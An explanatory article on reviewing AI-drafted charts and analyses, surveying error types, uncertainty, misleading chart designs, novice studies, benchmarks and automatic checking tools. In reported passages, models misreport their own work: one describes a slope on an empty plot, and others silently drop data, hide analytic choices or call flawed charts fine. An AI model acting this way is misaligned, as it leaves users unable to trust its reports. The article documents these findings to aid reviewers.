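# Human review of AI-drafted charts and how model uncertainty is shown to analysts

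## AI-drafted analyses and the people who check them

An AI-drafted analysis starts when someone types a question about a spreadsheet or database in ordinary language. A language model then writes a query or short program, runs it, draws a chart and adds a few sentences on what the chart shows. The reviewer is the person who accepts, corrects or rejects that draft before anyone uses it.

Software that draws charts on request predates language models. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) trace its history through three systems. Eviza took successive questions about a chart already on the screen, NL4DV translated a question into a formal chart specification, and Tableau's Ask Data answered questions about a data source prepared in advance. Language models that write code accept much looser requests, and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can now clean the data, do the calculations,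 draw the chart and comment on it in one conversation.

The companies that build the models already use them to analyze their own data. Anthropic answers 95% of its internal business-data questions through its Claude models, with about 95% accuracy overall (Anthropic, 2026). VentureBeat reported that more than 4,000 of OpenAI's 5,000 employees use the data team's tools, and OpenAI says nearly all of its product team uses data agents, which are models that carry out an analysis over several steps. Anthropic's figures imply that Claude answers 950 of every thousand questions and gets roughly 48 of them wrong. Many of the wrong answers look just like the right ones, so someone has to check the answers to find the errors.

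### From request to chart

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *nvBench 2.0*, break the path from request to chart into steps, using the request "Show the gross trend of comedy and action movies by year". The model first selects the data, keeping only the two genres and choosing either the worldwide or the local column for "gross". Next it picks a chart type, and "trend" suits either a line or bars. It then assigns columns to the axes, groups the dates into years and aggregates the takings within each year. With two possible columns and two possible chart types, the request has four valid charts. Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization*, surveyed 48 papers and also include fetching data from outside sources before these steps and sense-making after them, which includes the written finding.

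A smaller case makes it easier to see how the steps fail. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, imagine three analysts at a company that sells goods online. They want to know how many distinct products bought in November later came back. Cut down to three rows, their table of November orders might look like this:

| Product | Units ordered | Status |
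|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Returned |
| B | 3 | Returned |
| C | 1 | Delivered |

One of the three, Alex, uploads the table to an AI assistant and asks, "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The assistant answers 5 because it adds up the units in the returned orders, 2 + 3. Alex meant products, and only A and B were returned, so the answer should have been 2. The draft chart shows a bar of height 5 labeled "Items returned, November". The assistant filtered and summed the data correctly, and the label repeats Alex's own word, "items". The three analysts are fictional, but Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that runs code, made this mistake on a table of Amazon orders that Gu and colleagues gave it.

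Errors in other steps can be just as hard to notice. If the model omits the filter on status, the count of products becomes 3. If it joins the orders to a table of parcels, and B's three units were shipped in two boxes, B's row appears twice and the total of returned units rises to 8. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, list faulty joins, filter errors and unhandled missing values as common failures that can silently invalidate a result. A model that counts rows when the analyst wanted distinct products gets 2, which is correct only by luck, because one more returned order for product A would raise the row count to 3 without changing the number of products.

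A chart can also be drawn wrongly from correct numbers. *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a chart designer whose model coloured high temperatures blue and low ones red. The written finding may also go beyond the data. In one session that Lee and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT attributed swings in cars' fuel efficiency to the oil crisis and emission rules, neither of which was in the dataset. Blaming November's returns on poor quality would be the same mistake, since the order table doesn't record why items were returned.

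In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off, on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The answers were numbers, series and rankings, with no charts. Necula ran each question three times under each of four conditions and counted an answer as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all right. When the model had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of its 90 programs ran, and 46 of those 71 (65%) gave a wrong answer without an error message. Adding a card that described the dataset's codes and units cut that share to 33%, mostly because the number of cases with wrong filters fell from 39 to 4. With the card and up to three attempts whenever a program failed, 21% to 23% of the answers from programs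 that ran were still wrong.

Some apparent model errors come from the request. In a first run, Necula did not specify whether the unit should be a code or a phrase, or how to label the entries in a ranking, and the scoring program rejected answers that didn't match the format it expected. Those omissions alone lowered measured accuracy by 23 points in one condition. "Items" is a similar omission. In *DV-World*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built chart requests with an average of 3.17 deliberate gaps per task to test whether models ask about them. A system in actual use may ask and get no reply. Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's agent then uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth that gives no dates.

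Choosing the right column is harder in a large company than in a three-row table. Anthropic says its most common failure is being unable to match a concept, such as revenue for a given product, to the one correct table, column and definition, usually because several near-duplicates exist. Definitions also change. Anthropic gives Claude written guidance on which tables to use, and before the company began maintaining that guidance systematically, accuracy on its test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month.

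### Three kinds of uncertainty

Data uncertainty is doubt about a quantity because the data are a sample, contain measurement error or are incomplete. If the three-row table is the full record, there is no data uncertainty, and the company knows that two products had returns and that five units came back. If the company exported the table on 30 November, the totals are uncertain because some November purchases will come back in December. There is also uncertainty if the three products are a random sample from a large catalogue and the company wants to estimate the share of all its products that have returns. The estimate is then 2 out of 3, or 67%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 94% (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples). A chart would show that range as an error bar.

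Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the draft correctly answers the question. It can be large even when data uncertainty is zero. The 5 on Alex's chart is the wrong answer, although it is an exact sum over a complete table. Researchers try to express this doubt as a confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that an output is correct. Asking the model again catches some errors, since the same input can produce different output. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) names this non-determinism as one source of uncertainty in AI-assisted results. Asking again does not reveal an error the model repeats, such as reading "items" as units and returning 5 each time.

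An error bar doesn't show whether the model estimated the right quantity. Suppose the analyst wanted the share of products returned, but the model estimates the share of units from a sample of six units across three products. It finds that 5 of the 6 units were returned, or 83%, and Wilson's formula gives an interval from 44% to 97% if each unit counts as a separate observation. The formula uses only the number of units and the number returned, so the interval can't reveal that the analyst wanted the share of products. The interval for units is also narrower than the one for products, 53 percentage points against 73, because the formula counts six observations instead of three. With ten thousand orders, the error bar would shrink almost to nothing while the chart still showed the wrong quantity, and a reader who took short bars as a sign of reliability would trust it more.

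*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "object of concern" for whatever a signal of uncertainty is about. A low confidence score beside the answer 5 is about the output, while a note that "items" could mean units or products is about the request. An error bar is about the value of a quantity and doesn't account for the possibility that the model picked the wrong quantity.

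Analytic-choice uncertainty is the spread of results across defensible ways of analysing the same data. Which ways are defensible depends on how specific the request is. Suppose a manager asks only how bad November's returns were, and five of six units (83%) and two of three products (67%) came back. An analyst could defend either figure. If the manager had asked for distinct products, a chart of units would be a mistake.

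Defensible choices in an analysis can lead to opposite trends. In the sessions that Lee and colleagues studied, two people asked ChatGPT about trends in film budgets and takings and got line charts that looked almost the same but showed opposite trends. One chart showed the yearly average per film and the other showed the yearly total. Both calculations have their uses, and they can differ because a total can rise when studios release more films, even as the average film earns less. Lee and colleagues count these choices among the decisions that ChatGPT made without disclosing them, and someone who saw only one chart would have had little reason to suspect that the other was possible.

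### From making an analysis to judging one

Alex's two colleagues in the scenario do the work by hand. Jane filters a spreadsheet by month and status and sees two rows left. Kate writes code in a notebook and prints the intermediate tables as she goes. Neither is looking for the mistake Alex missed, but both see the rows as they work and get an answer of 2. Alex gets a finished answer, reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts it, and learns of the error only by comparing notes. This is overreliance, which means accepting an incorrect AI output.

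Analysts used to check an analysis in the course of doing it, but once a model does the work, checking becomes a separate job. Fekete and colleagues call the time and effort needed to assess an output "verification cost". OpenAI's data team told VentureBeat that its agent saves two to four hours per query, though a careful reviewer has to spend some of that time checking the result. Spivak and colleagues found the same change among chart designers, whose effort moves from writing code to stating goals, picking out what is useful and judging quality.

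Many of the people who check AI-drafted analyses do not have "analyst" in their job title. Gu and colleagues recruited 22 professionals with data analysis experience at a large software company to check AI-written analyses. Ten were program managers, four were software engineers, and one was a data analyst by title. Thirteen rated themselves no better than "somewhat comfortable" with programming. One program manager, who had ten years' experience and analysed data every day, approved the answer of 5 in the returned-goods task. This reviewer looked at the original data but used the AI's own explanation and code to work out the expected result, which then matched the AI's answer.

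Chart designers are trained to judge how a chart reads. Spivak and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in eight countries in the autumn of 2025. Seventeen used language models to design charts and 13 used them to clean and prepare data, so most were also responsible for calculations a model had written. One described code that runs but groups the data wrongly, producing results that "usually look very fine at first glance".

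Policy analysts work from official statistics like those in Necula's test, where a change in percent and a change in percentage points are different numbers but both look plausible. Intelligence analysts often write for readers who cannot see the underlying material, so the analyst's own review is the main safeguard.

These tools appeal most to managers and other staff with no training in data work. Lee and colleagues watched 20 untrained people, 14 of them students, use ChatGPT for 60 charting sessions. In 26 sessions, the person ended up with at least one chart that was hard or impossible to read, or wrote down a false conclusion. Participants tried to verify the data or the method behind a chart three times across all 60 sessions, and their average confidence in the results was 3.73 out of 5. Anthropic assumes that such users cannot validate an answer, so it tries to make the data foolproof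 before they ask a question. It still requires a person to sign off on anything going to its leadership, and it has no robust solution yet for plausible wrong answers that nobody questions.

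## What can be wrong with an AI-drafted chart

Suppose a shop had 50 returns in October and 55 in November, and a manager asks a model for a chart comparing the two months. The draft can go wrong in four ways. The model's code may fail to produce a chart, or the chart may be too garbled to read. The chart may plot the wrong data, say 50 and 48, because a filter dropped some of November's returns. It may plot 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45, which makes November's bar twice as tall as October's. Or the chart may be fine, but the sentence beside it blames a bad supplier when the chart has no data on suppliers.

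Each fault calls for a different check. A blank chart is obvious, and a reader can spot an odd axis from the tick labels. Wrong data often aren't visible in the chart, so the reviewer has to check the source rows or the code. The reviewer also has to compare the text with the chart claim by claim to catch unsupported sentences.

### Charts that fail to render or cannot be read

When a program stops with an error message, the user knows there is no chart. A failure is harder to notice when the software reports success. *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* (Han, McNutt and Isaacs, 2026) describes a request to GPT-5 for a radar chart, which draws each team as a polygon around a central point. GPT-5 wrote it in Vega-Lite, a common language for describing charts, but used position settings that Vega-Lite doesn't support for lines and areas. The result had a title and a legend of team names,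 with almost nothing drawn between them. A test that checks only whether an image appeared would pass it.

Interactive charts can fail in more ways. *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) includes an interface by Claude 4.5 Opus that had all its parts but did not render because of a data validation error. In the sessions Lee and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model sometimes interpreted a chart that had not appeared. It wrote of "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty plot of horsepower against fuel economy.

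Whether a chart is readable also depends on the question the reader wants to answer. One participant in the same research asked for a different colour for each of about 700 items. A scatterplot of films coloured that way would still show whether expensive films tend to earn more, but nobody could use the colours to find a particular film. Lee and colleagues therefore graded charts by degree of usability, calling a chart "unusable" if no interpretation was possible and "less usable" if it supported little or only trivial interpretation.

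### Charts of the wrong data

A charting program draws whatever numbers it receives. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden hallucinations" for errors that occur before the chart is drawn and can't be seen in it. The model may extract the wrong data, for example by copying a figure from the wrong row, or it may miscalculate. If revenue rises from 200 to 250, growth is 50 / 200, or 25%. A model that divides by the new figure instead gets 50 / 250, or 20%, and the bar drawn at 20% gives the reader no sign of the mistake.

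Tang and colleagues separately scored how well models extracted numbers and how well they calculated new ones from them, using 1,482 tasks drawn from scientific papers, company filings and market reports. A score of 1 means the model produced every required value and no others. On scientific papers trimmed to the relevant data, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.79 for extraction but only 0.23 for calculation. On market reports supplied as page images, Gemini 3 Pro's programs produced a chart 98% of the time, and the charts passed 74% of the visual checks, but the model scored 0.20 for extraction and 0.45 for calculation.

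That last pair of scores is odd, since correct calculations normally need correct inputs. The model may have used some numbers without listing them. The scoring also compares values without checking their labels, and Tang and colleagues call the scores approximate. These tasks are much harder than charting a clean spreadsheet, because the market reports averaged 218 pages. The scores are therefore poor estimates of everyday error rates, but they show that a chart's appearance is a poor guide to whether its numbers are right.

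Omitted data are harder to judge, because leaving data out can be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped cars listed with 0 horsepower, film genres with very few films, and a year with only five entries, all without telling the user. The 0 horsepower values are almost certainly gaps in the records, so most analysts would drop those cars too. But a film investor might want to know about a rare genre. Even when an omission is defensible, a reader who doesn't know about it will assume the chart covers the whole dataset.

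### Twelve misleading designs

A chart of correct data can still mislead through its design. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts, mostly from websites that gather bad or good examples. About 69% of the charts in this collection, called Misviz, have at least one of 12 misleading designs.

| Misleading design | What goes wrong | Share of all charts in Misviz |
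|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The sizes of bars, slices or other shapes do not match their value labels | 32.6% |
| 3D | Three-dimensional effects distort the sizes of shapes | 14.0% |
| Truncated axis | An axis does not start at zero and so exaggerates differences | 8.7% |
| Inappropriate use of pie chart | The slices are not parts of one whole | 6.2% |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Evenly spaced ticks stand for uneven steps in value | 5.1% |
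| Dual axis | Two parallel number axes have different scales | 3.0% |
| Inconsistent binning size | Groups, such as age bands, cover unequal ranges | 2.8% |
| Discretized continuous variable | Categories split a continuous scale and exaggerate differences at the boundaries | 1.9% |
| Inappropriate use of line chart | A line is used in an unusual way, such as joining unordered categories | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate item order | Labels follow an unconventional order, such as dates out of sequence | 1.5% |
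| Inverted axis | Values run against convention, such as increasing downward | 1.2% |
| Inappropriate axis range | The range is so wide or narrow that it hides or exaggerates the trend | 1.1% |

Several common errors distort how values compare. One is misrepresentation, where a bar's height doesn't match its label. If three bars are labeled 20, 25 and 40 but the middle one is 35 units tall, it looks closer to the 40 than to the 20, although its value is closer to 20. In a tilted 3D pie, two slices of 25% can look unequal because the front one also shows its outer edge. On an axis that starts at 45, bars for 50 and 55 are 5 and 10 units tall, so a difference of 10% looks like a doubling.

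Pie charts are misleading when people can give more than one answer. If 60% of customers use email, 50% use the phone and 40% use chat, the shares add up to 150%. The email slice fills 60 / 150 of the circle, or 40%, and the chart makes it look as if each customer uses only one channel. An axis can also have uneven ticks. If it shows 10, 20, 40 and 45 at equal distances, a rise from 20 to 40 looks the same size as a rise from 40 to 45.

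The percentages in the table describe charts that people posted online, often because they were bad, so they are a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. Misrepresentation is probably much rarer in AI drafts, since a plotting library calculates the height of each bar from the data. Truncated axes may be more common. Lee and colleagues counted 50 among 178 ChatGPT charts, although many of the charts were scatterplots or line charts, where truncation is less clearly a fault.

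The list also doesn't cover every way a chart can mislead. Tonglet and colleagues started from 74 categories in earlier research and removed the rare ones, those that confuse readers without distorting the data, and those that take specialist knowledge to notice, such as using red for Democrats in a chart about US politics. They also left out charts that break no design rule but mislead in support of a particular claim. The two film charts in Lee and colleagues' study, one of yearly averages and the other of yearly totals, could both pass all 12 checks even though they support opposite conclusions.

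Some categories overlap. For example, a time axis that runs backwards could count as an inverted axis or as an inappropriate order. When Tonglet and colleagues had people with PhDs label the charts, their agreement on the type of fault was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An error can fall between wrong data and misleading design. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a line chart of daily ferry boardings, it chose the right columns but did not specify the order of the days, so Vega-Lite sorted them alphabetically, from Friday and Monday through to Wednesday. Every point had the correct value, but the line did not show how boardings rose and fell over the week.

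### When a truncated axis misleads

Misviz defines a truncated axis as one that does not start at zero. This definition suits bar charts, where readers compare lengths. Line charts show values through position and slope, and many designers are less strict about starting them at zero. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) collects the competing advice. Darrell Huff, in *How to Lie With Statistics*, wanted every chart of positive values to start at zero. Alberto Cairo usually asks for zero only when height or length represents the value. Chad Skelton wants most line charts to start at zero too, but allows exceptions where zero is arbitrary or where a small change matters.

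Temperature illustrates both exceptions. Suppose a patient's temperature rises from 37°C to 39°C. On an axis from 0 to 40, the rise takes up 5% of the chart's height and looks trivial. On an axis from 36 to 40, it takes up half the height, which better reflects what the change means for the patient. *National Review* once tweeted a temperature chart whose axis started at 0°F, which made climate warming almost invisible. Tonglet and colleagues use a similar chart to illustrate an inappropriate axis range, so a reviewer who insisted on starting the axis at zero to fix one fault in their list could create another.

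Correll and colleagues then tested whether line charts are safer than bar charts. Each participant saw 48 simple charts, with axes starting at 0, 25 or 50, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis at 25 instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Ratings did not differ significantly between bars and lines. The analysis included only 39 people, so it could have missed a small difference, but it gave no sign that line charts are immune to the effect.

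Warning readers that the axis was cut didn't reliably help. In a second experiment, a visible break in the bars or a fade at their base made no significant difference to severity ratings, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). In a third, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. Their estimates of the change were about equally accurate wherever the axis started, but they still rated the change as more severe when more of the axis was missing.

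Correll and colleagues reject a strict division into honest and dishonest axes and advise designers to consider how large a change has to be before it matters. That is a better test for a reviewer than whether the axis starts at zero. An axis can fairly make a two-degree fever look dramatic to a doctor, but it would mislead a shop if it did the same for two extra returns in a thousand, because that increase probably doesn't matter.

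### Text that claims more than the chart shows

An AI's comment on a chart can be true even if the chart does not support it. In a study by Lee and colleagues, ChatGPT drew a bar chart of return on investment by film genre for one participant, then commented on the genres' budgets, which the chart did not show. The budgets were in the dataset, so the comment could have been right. Lee and colleagues found 12 claims of this kind, and another 13 that the chart did support but that were hard to confirm because of clutter or repeated colours. To keep an unsupported claim, a reviewer has to check it against the data as a separate finding.

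A reader can check a factual statement, such as which bar is tallest, in seconds, but people may disagree about whether a line shows a "sharp decrease". ChatGPT made factual statements about only 9 of the 178 charts. It described broader patterns for 53 and used knowledge from outside the dataset for 36.

A model can also prepare the right chart and then misreport it, an error that a reviewer who checks only the chart would miss. *WidgetVA* (2026) tested models on answering questions by filtering, sorting and selecting data in interactive charts, and scored the steps and the final view separately from the answer. In one case, a GPT model chose the right categories, sorted the bars and highlighted the leaders, then answered "West" when the correct answer was "East". Under one test condition, the GPT model took good steps and reached a good view but gave a wrong answer in 3.8% of attempts,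 compared with 13.5% for a Gemini model and 16.8% for a Qwen model.

### Twenty novices and 178 charts

Lee and colleagues' study gives the most detailed account of what happens when untrained people encounter all these faults together. Each participant received a dataset of films or cars and used ChatGPT for three tasks, such as comparing genres for a film investor. They had no time limit, and afterwards wrote down three to five findings per task. Three researchers with visualization experience then reviewed the conversations and agreed on which faults were present.

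The 60 sessions produced 178 charts, and almost a quarter were either unusable (22) or less usable (20). Most of the unusable charts resulted from coding errors or severe clutter. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. The most common flaws were missing units (70 cases) and labels that did not suit the data (68), such as scientific notation for sums of money. Only 22 sessions included a chart that matched the design the researchers considered best for the task, although they accepted other sound designs when judging quality.

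ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or less usable charts as a problem. In 12 cases its responses did not mention the fault, and in the other 30 they presented an improvement as optional. The participants rarely checked anything themselves and often trusted charts because they looked clean. One participant described the charts, which averaged 2.4 flaws each, as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand".

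Participants wrote down 11 false findings. They copied none of them from ChatGPT's text, and 10 came from charts with poor design or readability. They had drawn these conclusions by reading the charts themselves, so telling users to do that would not have prevented the errors.

Asking for repairs often failed as well. Participants tried 16 times to remove clutter, and 11 of those attempts did not work. One said a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". More detailed instructions did not guarantee better charts either. All the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions in which people specified or questioned the design, rather than the 23 in which they left it to ChatGPT. Those 37 sessions were longer and included more unclear or unworkable requests, so the pattern doesn't mean that taking control causes bad charts.

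Lee and colleagues also sent the opening request of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 design flaws and Claude's 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first charts. The researchers counted no unusable charts from Gemini or Claude and four from ChatGPT. The zero for Claude seems inconsistent with their report that some of its charts failed to render or had no data, but it may reflect how they counted views within an interactive dashboard.

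Better-looking charts did not always come with more accurate text. Claude's text included 13 claims that its charts could not support, while Gemini's included 4. Claude's text also gave the number of films analysed as 719, but the dataset had 709 rows.

The study is good evidence that these failures occur and that novices miss them, but its rates should not be applied to experienced analysts or newer models. All the participants were between 18 and 30, most were students, and none had a personal stake in the answer. The datasets were small and familiar. The researchers reached their judgements by discussion and did not measure how often their independent judgements agreed. The comparison with Gemini and Claude covers only first responses, with no person to ask a follow-up question or notice a mistake.

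### How the faults change as models improve

Weaker models often fail to produce a chart at all, while stronger ones tend to produce a chart with errors. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,896 tasks built from real datasets. The models had to recreate a complex chart from its image, recreate it from the image and the raw data, or correct a faulty chart over several turns. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, often called functions that did not exist or laid panels on top of each other. Proprietary models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made few syntax errors. They mostly made data-mapping errors, where the chart has the right structure but a series is on the wrong axis or has the wrong visual form. For instance, if a temperature line is plotted against a rainfall axis, 20°C reads as 20 mm.

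"Few syntax errors" describes some models better than others. When the models worked from raw data, 86% of Claude 4.5 Opus's programs ran, compared with 65% of GPT-5.1's and 49% of the best open-weight model's. On less demanding charts, *PlotGen-Bench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that open models' programs ran about as often as proprietary models' programs, but the open models' charts matched the originals less closely. GPT-5 scored 79.7 out of 100 for visual match, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 64.6.

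Zhang and colleagues also found that models often made a requested correction but broke something else that had been right, which they call "regressive editing". This resembles the failed repairs in the ChatGPT sessions, but here the models included Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and experts gave the instructions. A reviewer who asks for a new axis label therefore has to check the whole chart again.

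Smaller models still show the full range of faults. *IChart2Code* (2026) tested 1,508 interactive charts by four models, and 19.1% did not run. Among those that did, the failure rate was 25.8% for the data and 41.3% for visual features such as text and annotations. The most common fault was failing to run or load for GPT-5.4 mini, missing or wrongly added data for Qwen3-VL-Plus, and incorrect text for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

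Many drafting tools have the model write a chart specification, a structured description that other software turns into a picture. Han and colleagues collected 1,223 of these from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, covering 41 charting tasks in 10 specification languages. All but one were valid as structured text, but only 964 produced an image. Nearly half the failures came from ChartML, a new language unfamiliar to all three models. Of the 964 images, 548 failed at least one of the researchers' 11 criteria. Half of Gemini's images met all 11, compared with 41% of Qwen's and 38% of GPT-5's.

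The errors fell into four groups:

- **Encoding mismatch:** the model picks the right column but puts it in the wrong place. Gemini had to colour a chart of monthly donations by channel, such as web or mobile. It entered the channels as names of datasets, which in that language did not give each wedge the right colour.
- **Layout errors:** the model places each part reasonably but leaves too little room, so that a legend runs into the title.
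- **Missed defaults:** the model leaves out a setting and the software fills it in badly, as with the alphabetical weekdays.
- **Failed workarounds:** the language lacks the requested chart type and the model builds a substitute that loses its meaning, as with the empty radar chart.

Han and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, gave the models no documentation and ran each task once. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the images, and one of the researchers then checked the scores. The pass rates would probably rise if the models had documentation and could look at their own charts.

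Coding agents do get that chance, since they can run a program and revise it. *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for two of them on 2,672 charting tasks from course notebooks, scientific papers and the website Our World in Data. Strong systems now almost always produce a chart. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did best at reproducing the data in the reference chart, with a similarity of 0.81 out of 1, but this fell to 0.69 on the Our World in Data tasks. It scored about five points higher on chart correctness than Codex with GPT-5. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what the best systems can do.

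A chart with a low similarity score may still be correct. The Our World in Data requests started as drafts of about 50 words, and a short request can allow more than one reasonable selection of countries or years. The software around the model also affects the result. Codex and LIDA, an older charting tool, both used GPT-5 on those tasks, but Codex completed all of them and scored 74% for correctness, while LIDA completed 79% and scored 54%. A reviewer who knows only which model was used therefore cannot tell how many faults to expect.

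## Automatic checks for misleading charts

Software can help find these faults. It can apply fixed rules to the chart's specification, have a vision model inspect the finished image, or recalculate the figures from the data and compare them with the chart and its text. Each method examines different material, so each misses different faults.

### Three kinds of check

A rule-checking tool, which programmers call a linter, works like a spelling checker. For example, to check the rule that a bar chart's axis must start at zero, the linter reads the chart type from the specification. If the type is "bar", it finds the axis that sets the length of the bars and looks up where that axis starts, or works out the charting software's default if the specification leaves it out. It prints a warning if the starting value isn't zero. The result is the same every time, and anyone can read the rule behind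 it. *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) traces the idea to a linter that McNutt and Kindlmann wrote in 2018 for Matplotlib, a Python charting library.

Alex's chart of returned goods passes this check because it has one labeled bar of height 5 on an axis that starts at zero. The specification does not record that Alex wanted to count products while the model added up units.

A vision model needs only an image of the chart, so it works on a screenshot when nobody has the code. The software sends it the image with a question, often with a list of faults and their definitions, and the model returns the faults it finds. It can detect problems that are hard to write as rules, but it can't detect what the chart leaves out. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excluded two faults, missing data and concealed uncertainty, from a test of fault detection because, like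 Alex's chart, the charts with those faults did not look misleading on their own.

In the third check, a program recalculates the requested figure from the source table, compares it with the plotted values in the specification and the numbers in the text, and reports any that differ by more than rounding. This catches Alex's error if the program counts distinct products, which gives 2, but not if it sums the units in returned orders, which gives the same wrong 5. Even a simple upper limit would help, because the table has only three products, so 5 can't have been returned.

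| Fault in the returned-goods chart | Rules on the specification | Vision model on the image | Recalculation from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axis starts at 4 | Catch it | Can catch it | Misses it, since the value is unchanged |
| A legend covers the bar | Miss it unless a rule covers layout | Can catch it | Misses it |
| A repeated row raises the total to 8 units | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it |
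| The text blames poor quality | Miss it | Can catch it if it also gets the text | Misses it unless the program looks for data on reasons |
| The bar shows 5 units instead of 2 products | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it only if the program counts products |

### Rules, classifiers and general models on Misviz

Tonglet and colleagues tested rules, general models and trained classifiers on the same charts. They used the 2,604 real charts in Misviz and generated 57,665 synthetic ones, called Misviz-synth, each with at most one of the 12 misleading designs. Because they drew the synthetic charts with Matplotlib from Our World in Data tables, they had the exact label and position of every axis tick.

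The linter covers six of the 12 designs. It flags a vertical axis that starts above zero, an axis that runs backwards, two vertical axes with different labels, dates out of order, uneven ticks, and groups of unequal size. The first rule applies to every chart type, so it would flag a line chart of a patient's temperature that starts at 36°C. It doesn't check horizontal axes, so it would miss a horizontal bar chart with a truncated axis.

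The classifiers are smaller models trained on the synthetic charts to predict one fault or none. The nine general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, received definitions of the faults but no training on the task. The false-alarm figures below are approximate, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

| Check | Synthetic: misleading charts flagged | Synthetic: sound charts flagged | Real: misleading charts flagged | Real: sound charts flagged |
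|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with ticks read from the image | 50% | 1% | 20% | 27% |
| Classifier, with image and ticks | 93% | 63% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 51% | 94% | 39% |
| o3 | 69% | 34% | 90% | 32% |

On synthetic charts, the rules rarely raised a false alarm but missed half the misleading charts. On real charts, the same rules flagged a larger share of the sound charts than of the misleading ones, which is worse than flagging at random. They did worse there because the model that read the axis ticks from the image had been trained only on Matplotlib charts, and it failed on the more varied axes in charts that people post online.

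A tool that drafts charts doesn't have this problem, because it already has the chart's specification. When Tonglet and colleagues gave the rules the exact axis ticks of the synthetic charts, 99.7% of the charts flagged were misleading. That figure is probably optimistic for everyday use, since they designed the rules on charts from the same synthetic collection. They recommend rules and classifiers where the table and axis values are available, and general models for images found online.

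General models did better than the classifier on real charts, but they often named the wrong fault. The model o3 listed exactly the right faults for 59% of the misleading charts, and GPT-4.1 did so for 54%. The classifier did so for 12%, down from 70% on synthetic charts. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts and found that 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting a dual axis because a chart had several lines. Another 10 came from misjudging the size of bars or slices, which software can calculate exactly if it has the chart's specification.

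A flag is also more informative on Misviz than it would be in an office, because 69% of Misviz's charts are misleading. If only 100 of 1,000 drafts were misleading and GPT-4.1 kept the same error rates, it would flag 94 of those 100 and about 350 of the 900 sound charts. Only about one flag in five would be correct.

### False alarms and misses in newer models

Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, tested 16 models on 2,336 social media posts about COVID-19, each with a chart and caption. Earlier researchers had labeled half of the posts misleading. Blasilli and Angelini told the models that a chart might or might not be misleading but gave them no list of faults to look for.

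GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the weakest model scored 0.04. GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but its precision of 56% implies that it also flagged about two thirds of the sound ones. Google's Gemma 3 flagged almost every chart. Three models, including Llama 4 Maverick, flagged fewer charts but caught only about half of the misleading ones.

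The models' explanations would not help a reviewer spot the false alarms. Blasilli and Angelini compared the explanations by meaning and found that those for misleading and sound charts overlapped almost completely, clustering by the chart's subject rather than the type of error. But some of the false alarms may be fair criticism. The labels covered errors of reasoning, such as cherry-picking, as well as design faults, and the researchers call the judgement "often subjective".

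Blasilli and Angelini also ran the models on 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% to 94% of them, depending on the prompt, and the researchers attribute this to correct detection. That is hard to confirm because the gallery has no sound charts. The same model flagged many sound charts in the COVID-19 posts, so its high rate here could partly reflect a tendency to flag charts whether or not they are deceptive.

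Seto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, along with a list of possible faults and their definitions. On the corrected charts, Claude reported 250 faults that weren't there, GPT-5.2 reported 418 and Gemini 625. These totals average between 0.9 and 2.2 false reports per chart, but one chart can have several false reports, so they don't show what share of charts had a false alarm. The most common false report across the three models was that something was too small, though whether it is depends partly on the screen.

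The same models answered between 80% and 94% of ordinary chart-reading questions correctly, and they beat the general public on most of them. Claude had the lowest reading score but was the best at finding faults. Its reading score is probably too low, because the scoring program marked some long answers wrong even though they reached the right conclusion.

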